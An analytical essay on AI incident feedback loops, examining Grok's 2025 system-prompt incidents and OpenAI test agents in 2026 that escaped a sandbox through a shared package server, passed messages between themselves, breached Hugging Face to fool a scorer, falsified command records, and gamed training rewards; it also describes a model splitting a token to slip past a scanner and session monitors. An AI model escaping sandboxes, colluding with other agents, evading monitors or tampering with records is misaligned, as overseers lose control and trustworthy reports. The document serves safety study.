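# Feedback loops in AI risk management: how incidents should change safeguards, and what follows when one breach is left open

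## What an incident feedback loop is, and how one open breach leads to the next

An incident feedback loop is the process by which an organisation responds to a safety failure with a change that makes the next failure less likely. Aviation, health care and heavy industry do this formally, collecting reports of accidents and near misses and using them to decide what to change. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need the same process because tests before release catch only the failures that testers think of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system in public use can fail through attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody saw in the laboratory.

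The word "incident" covers any event in which a system caused harm or crossed a safety limit that it should have kept. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. For an incident to improve the safeguards, seven things have to happen:

1. Detect. Someone notices that the system has crossed a limit.
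2. Escalate. The warning reaches a person with the authority to act on it.
3. Contain. That person stops the incident from continuing or spreading.
4. Find the cause. Investigators work out why the event was possible.
5. Change a safeguard. The organisation takes a corrective action, a change that removes the cause.
6. Check that it works. Someone later tests whether the corrective action prevents a recurrence (an effectiveness check).
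7. Look for the same weakness elsewhere. Someone searches other systems, teams or companies for it (an extent check).

An organisation can close an incident at any step in this list, which means recording that it needs no further action. Closing early is easy because the visible trouble usually ends at step three.

### Grok, February to July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot, Grok, on the social network X, where users can tag it in a post to get a reply. Grok's replies depend heavily on its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Three times in 2025, unwanted text in those instructions changed what Grok posted in public. xAI explained each incident, which makes the sequence unusually easy to follow, but nearly everything known about the causes comes from the company.

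In February, X users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt, which xAI let anyone read. The line told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, xAI had reverted it at once, and "the system is working as it should". Outsiders detected the problem and xAI contained it quickly, but the loop broke at step five. Babuschkin attributed the event to a newcomer who had not absorbed the company's culture, and he did not announce a change to who could edit the prompt in any of the posts that Nolan quotes.

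At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, somebody edited Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about a dog photograph or a baseball player. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern. A day later, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the same edit might explain this, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives.

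xAI restored the old prompt and published a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. Somebody had circumvented the review that prompt changes were supposed to pass. The company promised three safeguards: it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code; it would add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review; and it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. This was a much better response than February's, since xAI named a safeguard that had failed and undertook to strengthen it. It did not explain how anyone had got past the review.

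The May response lacked an extent check. The two safeguards meant to prevent or expose bad instructions both dealt with employees' edits to the prompt, but Grok could also be steered in other ways. The Decoder already had a hint of this from tests in April, in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for more openness about these other controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

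Over the 4 July weekend, xAI then updated the public prompt to tell Grok that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added a second set of instructions, which xAI described as deprecated, meaning old text that should no longer have been in use. For 16 hours Grok posted praise of Hitler and other antisemitic material, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times within an hour, according to a letter signed by members of both chambers of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

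The safeguards promised in May did poorly against this. xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a few lines, including the instruction that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's explanation at length. The programmer Simon Willison searched for the quoted line in the prompts xAI had published since May and did not find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he concluded that xAI was updating the public copy by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate". Anyone reviewing the GitHub page on the night of 7 July could have read the weekend's instruction about political incorrectness, but not the lines that xAI later blamed.

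Monitoring worked somewhat better, but slowly. xAI says its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and a full repost of its statement, *Groks instructies*, gives the time of the shutdown as 3:13 that afternoon. The bot therefore kept posting in public for at least three hours after staff saw the problem. xAI did not explain the delay, so an outsider cannot tell whether the warning was slow to reach someone with authority or that person hesitated.

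It is also unclear what happened to the review. xAI said in July that it tests changes to Grok before release, but its public explanation does not establish whether those tests missed the problem in the 7 July update or the update bypassed them. The first would call for better tests, and the second for a review step that nobody can bypass. On 21 July, the signatories of the U.S. Senate letter asked what checks xAI had actually enacted after its promise in May. An effectiveness check answers that question, which should have been asked inside the company two months earlier.

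### Disagreement about the cause

The cause of the July posts was disputed, and that cause determines what a corrective action would have to change. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Jewish Insider reported that xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, repeated this to lawmakers in August, calling the episode "a bug, plain and simple", confined to the layer that connects the model to X. Musk, however, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the large general model beneath the chatbot. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) includes his post.

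Both could be right. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that such models first learn from unfiltered online text, and that the changed instructions appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. If so, the appended lines triggered the output, but the material came from the training data. Deleting the lines removes that trigger but doesn't stop another from drawing out the same material.

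*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to sort such claims. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, but much of its scheme also fits chatbots. It separates system factors, contextual factors, and the model's own errors in handling a task. System factors include training data, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs. Contextual factors include hostile text in the material the model reads. The paper classifies Grok's May incident under the system prompt. On xAI's account, the July incident belongs under scaffolding, with provocative X threads as a contextual factor. The May safeguards protected the system prompt, so they did not cover a fault in the scaffolding.

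Sorting also depends on records. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep the technical logs of an incident together with the organisational records, including who approved what and by which route. Even good records may not show a single cause. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

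### Repair, corrective action and two kinds of learning

Restoring an old prompt is a repair. It ends the immediate effects but returns the system to the state that allowed the incident. A corrective action changes that state. xAI made the same repair in February and May, and in May it also promised corrective actions.

In July xAI deleted the appended instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's earlier replies to confirm that the bot no longer responded the same way. This was the only effectiveness check xAI described in the three episodes. It could show that those instructions no longer caused those replies, but it could not rule out another update adding different instructions. xAI also listed new "observability systems and pre-release processes", which might reduce that risk, but it gave no details.

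On the evening of 8 July, xAI had also mentioned a ban on hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Unlike a rule about prompt edits, a filter at that point can stop a bad reply whatever caused it. xAI didn't include this measure in the list of actions in its fuller statement a few days later.

In the 1970s, the organisational theorist Chris Argyris drew a related distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the goals and rules they were working by. His example was a thermostat, which turns on the heat whenever the room drops below a set temperature. In double-loop learning, people also ask whether the goals and rules are right. A stricter review of prompt edits is single-loop learning, and often that is all an organisation needs.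 Single-loop learning fails when the rule itself produces the incidents. xAI itself put the instruction to make politically incorrect claims in Grok's public prompt and, as NPR reported, removed it on 8 July. Stricter review cannot stop a change like this if the reviewers want it. The double-loop question for xAI was whether a bot that posts publicly, without a human reading its replies first, should be told to be engaging and unafraid of offence at all. According to xAI's own analysis, the instruction to be engaging was part of what led Grok to ignore its "core values".

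### How the steps multiply

A loop with seven steps is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven succeed is then 48% (0.9⁷). If one step falls to 30% while the others stay at 90%, the chance drops to 16%. Perfecting the other six would raise it only to 30%, so effort is nearly always best spent on the weak step. For the whole loop to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 98.5% of the time.

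Published figures for the individual steps are rare. For detection, Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, not limited to safety failures, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of cases. A company relying on monitors alone would have caught at most 61.7%. If detection succeeds at that rate instead of 90%, the loop completes 33% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since the analysis could count only incidents that someone noticed. The same data show why outside reports are useful. A second, independent detector raises the chance of detection, and X users and reporters served as one for xAI in February and May.

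The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one distracted manager or one unmonitored system can cause several steps to fail in the same incident. When failures coincide like this, more incidents get through all seven steps, and the chance of full success rises above 48%, to at most 90%. If failures never coincided, each step would fail in a different 10% of incidents, and the chance would fall to 30%. The calculation also counts partial success as failure, although an incident that someone contains but never investigates does less harm than one that continues.

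### Failures that spread and failures that follow

An unclosed loop can lead to two kinds of further failure. One is a fault that spreads within a single system in minutes or hours. In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems as tightly coupled when their parts affect one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. The July incident partly fit this description. According to xAI, the appended lines caused Grok to reinforce whatever leanings an X thread already contained, including hate speech, so that one hateful post made the next reply worse. This kind of spread can be contained with a filter, a limit on the rate of posting, or an off switch that someone is ready to use.

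A cascade, by contrast, is a series of separate safety events in which an earlier, unresolved one makes later ones more likely or more severe. The system may work normally for weeks or months between events, so an off switch doesn't help, and prevention depends on steps four to seven. One event can lead to the next in three ways.

The simplest is that the weakness stays open. In February one person could alter the instructions of a public system without approval, and in May somebody did so again. February was what safety engineers call a precursor, an earlier event that shows part of the causal path of a later, worse one. (The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had its precursors too.)

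A breach can also leave access or damage behind. An intruder may keep a stolen password after the company has patched the hole he came through. In Grok's case, there were many posts about "MechaHitler" on the web by mid-July, and the new model, Grok 4, could search the web when someone asked about its identity. Willison (2025) recorded the line that xAI then added to the prompt "to avoid the Hitler surname problem", which told the model not to trust outside sources about itself and to avoid searching for them. xAI had deleted the faulty instructions a week earlier, but posts about their effects had become input for Grok 4.

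On the third route, users, employees or models learn from the breach. For example, xAI said it switched Grok off on 8 July because of "increased abusive usage", and some users asked for "MechaHitler" back after the fix. Employees may learn that a breach without bad consequences is tolerable, a process called normalisation of deviance. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on a task. The model could learn to hide the behaviour instead, so the correction made later cheating harder to detect.

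How far Grok's three incidents form a cascade is debatable. The link between February and May is stronger, because both times somebody changed the prompt without approval. The July incident shares a more general weakness with them, since text could reach the live bot without an effective check on the complete set of instructions. No evidence shows that the May breach made July's more likely, but a wider search in May might have found the code path that failed in July. The Decoder, however, suspected in May that xAI was deliberately steering Grok towards Musk's politics. If so, the incidents would be the result of a policy, and better review would not have ended them.

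### What delay costs: an illustration

A simple model shows why the time to a fix can matter more than it seems. Suppose an open breach produces r further breaches a week on average, and a fix takes T weeks. Each breach then leads to R = rT others before someone closes it. Those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R) as long as R is below 1. The table uses an invented value of 0.2 for r, or one further breach every five weeks. Nobody has measured r for any AI company. The last column assumes that further breaches arrive at random.

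| Weeks to fix (T) | R | Expected total of breaches | Chance that nothing follows the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.0 | no finite value | 37% |

Doubling the delay from two weeks to four triples the expected total number of breaches. One extra day adds less than 0.1 breaches to that total when the fix takes two weeks, but more than 0.8 when it takes four. At five weeks, each breach leads to one more on average. The series still ends eventually, but the expected total is infinite because very long series raise the average without limit. At six weeks, R is 1.2, and the series has about a 31% chance of never ending by itself.

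The last column may be the more useful one for managers. A company that takes four weeks over each fix avoids another breach during that time in 45% of cases, and to people at the company those cases look like proof that four weeks is fast enough.

In this model, T is the time until a fix works, so a repair that leaves the underlying weakness in place does not end it. xAI says it reverted the February prompt immediately, but the weakness behind it was still there in mid-May, eleven weeks later.

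The formula assumes that every breach needs its own fix. That suits the second and third routes, where each event leaves new damage or teaches someone something new, but it overestimates the number of breaches on the first. If all the repeats come from one weakness, one corrective action ends them together. The expected total is then 1 + rT, which grows linearly with T and gives 1.8 breaches if the fix takes four weeks and 2 if it takes five. The model also holds r and T constant, although a second or third incident may bring public pressure that speeds up the fix, or may overload the people who have to make it. Finally, the model counts a rude reply and a dangerous one equally, although the breaches in a cascade can become more severe without becoming more frequent.

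Measuring r would require agreement on what counts as a further breach, but Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. In the Grok case, Lim described the July incident as an isolated bug. A group of senators later wrote a letter to the Secretary of Defense, reported by Jewish Insider, that listed Holocaust denial, racist ideology and sexual deepfakes of children together as Grok's "track record". Under Lim's description there is only one incident, so r cannot be estimated, whereas the senators' description implies a series that was still continuing.

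## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this about a week later. By then its staff had seen three warnings of similar behaviour, the first in late May. Most of what outsiders know about those warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. As with Grok, the main source is the company under examination, although this time it dated most events, often to the minute.

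The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The proof of success is a hidden string of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards. The other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

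OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that had no direct internet access in this test. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI deliberately let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a server that it ran internally and that could reach the internet. Many agents shared this server and used the same login. An agent that exploited the server to make other requests would therefore have internet access, and an agent that stored text on it could leave messages for other agents.

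### From the first message to the alarm

The table follows OpenAI's report. The third column covers only what people noticed at the time, since investigators reconstructed several of the events afterwards.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package server asking for a missing file, and other agents find it and add their own | OpenAI names nobody | None | A message board forms |
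| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none | Both continue |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call responders, who trace it to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue | Agents keep the administrator rights that they gained on the server a day earlier |
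| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic takes the server down | Incident responders, who find that agents had taken it over | Take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | OpenAI pauses a number of evaluations |
| 5–6 July | The takeover shows how agents became administrators | The same responders | Rebuild the server and block that route | The rebuild also wipes the message board |
| 7 July | The repairs are in place | OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | Restart the cyber evaluations | New agents start work |
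| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI names nobody | None | Agents look for help with their tasks on outside sites |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July and announces the breach on 16 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data | OpenAI does not yet suspect its agents |
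| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity by accounts tied to the server | OpenAI's responders | Stop the ExploitGym runs | On 20 July OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

Several other events went unnoticed at the time, as far as is known. An agent first wrote a stray file to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, another agent, stuck on a spreadsheet task whose source files it could not open, tried and failed to get online through the server. On 26 May, agents with limited internet access in an unrelated research project found Hugging Face login tokens that users had publicly exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but it was still a precursor in the sense used here because the July agents also began with exposed Hugging Face credentials.

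### Who knew about the message board

Two groups at OpenAI learned of the message board before the July repair. The internal team saw activity on it in late May, and the on-call responders identified it on 27 June. But neither finding reached the leaders who handled the 5 July incident and had to design the repair. They did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

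The responders of 27 June knew which evaluation had caused the alert, and that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the internal network. Both uses broke the isolation that the sandbox was supposed to provide. OpenAI does not explain why the staff advised against stopping the run. One possible reason is that a network scan can look normal in a test of hacking skill. Another is that they judged the event by the damage to systems, which seemed small, and gave less weight to what it revealed about the models. OpenAI's own diagnosis is closer to the second. The company says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

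The responders also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. Agents became administrators of the server on the evening of 26 June and were running their own code there by 29 June, but OpenAI dates its discovery of the administrator access to 5 July. Letting the run continue gave the agents eight more days.

No one put the reports together. The May team had seen messages and internet access, the June responders had seen messages and movement through the network, and the July responders had found the takeover of the server. Each finding could pass for a local fault, but together they describe a group of agents that shared methods, got online and took over the server they had in common.

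OpenAI's accounts of the July response also differ. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August at Black Hat, a security conference. In that version, OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them, but this was "not entirely successful". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the loss of the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Both versions may be partly true, since revoking credentials would have cut off posting whatever the responders intended. The difference matters because a team that set out to stop the messages would have had a reason to check, before the restart, whether agents could still send them.

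### Why the July repair failed

OpenAI made substantial repairs on 5 and 6 July. It rebuilt the server, removed new research runs' access to the shared login, blocked the path agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of request agents could send. It also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw.

This was a proper corrective action for the flaw that the responders had found. Agents tried again to become administrators on 9 July and failed, and they succeeded on 13 July only through a different flaw. The repair was less effective at blocking internet access. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but agents opened a page on a public bug-tracking site a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been online for less than two days.

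The message board also returned on 8 July, and patching a software flaw would not have prevented that. Agents had built the first board with login details OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. They built the main July board by creating folders whose names other agents could read, which took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). To close such a channel, someone first has to decide that messages between supposedly isolated agents are themselves a breach. The leaders who could have decided this in July did not know about the messages.

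The repair thus addressed only the takeover of the server. The incident could also have been described more broadly, as agents with unsolvable tasks pooling ways around their limits on a machine they all shared. That description would have suggested different changes, such as a separate package server for each agent or a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning. On 20 July, when OpenAI understood the problem, it first blocked all outbound network access for these workloads and then removed Artifactory from their environment. This closed every route through the server, including those nobody had found yet.

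OpenAI has not said what, if anything, it had to show before the stopped evaluations could resume. It says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but not whether it did so again after the repair. According to METR, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the restart, and many ran for several days.

The number of agents affects what a safe restart requires. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out, independently of the others. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). A trial with 100 agents would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, so a trial with no escape would have proved little. The message board increased the danger further, because it made one agent's discovery available to the rest. A sound restart condition would therefore have required OpenAI to assume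 that some agent would get out and to show that its staff would notice quickly. In fact, eleven days passed between the first renewed internet access and the alert that led to the shutdown.

### What the agents did after the restart

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main July message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

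The investigators traced the board to a single agent. It had worked out that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not give it the flag. It had also noticed other agents using the same server, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent did not know that others had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Agents had therefore invented the practice at least three times, once in May and twice on 8 July, which helps explain why wiping the first board achieved so little.

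Impossible tasks were common. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the flag improperly. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check and would have accepted the flags. The motive matters when choosing a corrective action, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped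 agents that already had them.

The same motive led some agents to tamper with their own records, which investigators rely on to find the cause of an incident. METR found falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small tests of a technique and were easy to spot once the investigators looked. METR found no sign of larger falsification but could not rule it out.

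### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's report gives much better evidence of what the agents did in July than of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw one from before the server was rebuilt. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the training that produced the behaviour, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. No outsider has therefore publicly confirmed OpenAI's account of who received the warnings and why the evaluation continued on 27 June.

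The investigation also had limits within its agreed scope. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. METR reports that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive.

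OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text except the scope and terms of the work. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

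On the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was also posted, a commenter blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently severe incidents. METR itself has asked for more than it got here. Its proposals, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include searching the training data for similar incidents and, for the most thorough investigations, removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

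The restricted investigation still corrected the public understanding of the agents' motive, and when the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited it back and provided more data. But investigating the feedback loop would require internal messages, on-call records and interviews with the people who made the decisions on 27 June and 7 July.

### How one breach led to the next

Each of the three routes of a cascade appears in this sequence, though the evidence for them is uneven.

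The package server's position between the agents and the internet remained a weakness. Agents had exploited it from 26 May. The July repair closed the routes that the responders knew about, but agents found another within two days. The link between the two escapes is well documented, because the same server, in the same role, let the agents out both times.

The best example of something left behind comes from after the intrusion. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. The key and the code for using it remained in a part of the server that any agent could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found them and used them to make themselves administrators again. These agents ran on a different internal model, so the second takeover cannot be explained as one unusually determined model continuing its work. If OpenAI had known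 of the theft on 13 July, it could have replaced the signing key and made the stolen copy useless. When responders cleaned up on 20 July, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

The third route was learning during training. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed those runs, it found that training had rewarded some cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social network whose interface offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed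 the time there and also earned a reward.

OpenAI measured how such behaviour changed over a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI notes that the research model trained while the first message board and the internet route were open.

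If the model learned from that access, no repair in July could undo the harm from the delay after the late-May sighting, because the model would keep the habits it had acquired even after the server was rebuilt without the old messages. This remains a hypothesis. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in July, and a rise in cheating during training does not show how the model would have behaved without it. Researchers could test this with the experiments METR proposes, which involve training a model without the suspect data.

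### The earlier posting to GitHub

OpenAI had already dealt with one sandbox escape, and it had done most of the steps well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's public instructions asked contributors to submit on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

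After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Reviewing single actions was inadequate. In one earlier case, the model had split a login token in two so that a scanner would not recognise it, and each step looked harmless alone.

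OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It found that they caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this test. Its account of the July repair mentions no such test and no condition for restarting.

The extent check was the weak point. The GitHub posting happened during an evaluation, yet OpenAI describes the new monitoring as a safeguard for internal deployment, in which its own staff use a model for their work. In August the company said its monitors of models' written reasoning had covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI does not say whether these included the session monitor it built after the GitHub posting. None of these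 monitors covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Even though some training was monitored, OpenAI discovered the rise in cheating there only by looking back.

There was a legitimate reason to leave some safeguards out of these evaluations, since a filter that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model hacks. But that reason applies only to safeguards that intervene. A monitor that just reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't affect the measurement until the person steps in.

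OpenAI does not date the GitHub posting, but its account, published on 20 July, says that access had resumed "several weeks" earlier. The lesson was therefore probably available before the restart of 7 July. OpenAI also said in the account that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since access resumed, but it was referring to one model in limited internal use. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were also establishing that other agents had broken into another company during evaluations.

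### Was the intrusion foreseeable?

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which concedes that its response was at fault.

Press coverage was harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the alert of 27 June and the sighting a month before it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* found the timeline the most interesting part of OpenAI's account and asked whether European reporting rules would cover the research model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. That criticism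 fits the period from 8 to 18 July, for which OpenAI reports no alert, but not 27 June, when a tool raised an alert and people correctly traced its source.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, is a real danger here because a table of warnings contains only the signals that turned out to matter. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its staff handled in May and June, or how many of those were harmless. If there were thousands, missing two is easier to understand. The intrusion also surprised people who work on such risks professionally. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her personal account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

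It is fairer to judge each decision by what the people involved knew and the rules they already had. The notes of 12 and 13 May don't count under this test, since OpenAI names nobody who saw them, but the late-May sighting does. The internal team saw agents using internet access that OpenAI had forbidden, and nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to see that a limit had failed. The events of 27 June also count, because the responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network. They might have had good reasons to let the run finish, but those reasons would not have justified keeping the finding from the leaders responsible for security incidents.

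The restart on 7 July is harder to judge. The leaders had closed the route they knew about, and it would be unfair to blame them for a flaw that neither they nor the server's maker had discovered. A fairer question is why they did not find out what the agents had been doing with their access. Their colleagues had worked out much of this ten days before the restart.

None of this establishes the claim in The Next Web's headline that an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI responded on 5 July, six days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and the response failed. The same repair in late May might have failed in the same way. To do better, its designers would have needed to know about the message board and treat it as part of the problem.

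OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim calls for some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they would be expected to detect it. Staff must also respond to an alert quickly. On 19 July the security tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

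## OpenAI's corrective actions and the incidents that tested them

After 20 July, OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping every workload that used the research model's family and locking up its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they found and shut down one more version from the same family, which the earlier search had missed even though a company's own model should be easy to recognise.

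OpenAI also restricted its other models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company says it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the post appeared. OpenAI imposed these restrictions because of the intrusion and because it judged on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework.

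All of this was containment. The lasting changes came in a plan that OpenAI published on 26 August as part of the technical report.

### The August plan

OpenAI lists most of the plan under "Changes made", but much of that section describes work that it "is developing" or "will" do. The table separates completed changes from unfinished work and adds what a later incident could show.

| Commitment | Status in August | What a later incident could show |
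|---|---|---|
| Isolation: risky workloads run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers, with no direct or indirect route to the live internet | In force for some workloads, while others stayed paused until they met the standard | Whether a single fault still lets an agent out |
| Monitoring: automated systems read models' reasoning and actions wherever models have tools | Required for training and evaluations with tools from GPT-5.6 Sol's level upward, and for all use of Astra with tools; full coverage was a goal | Whether a monitor sees the event |
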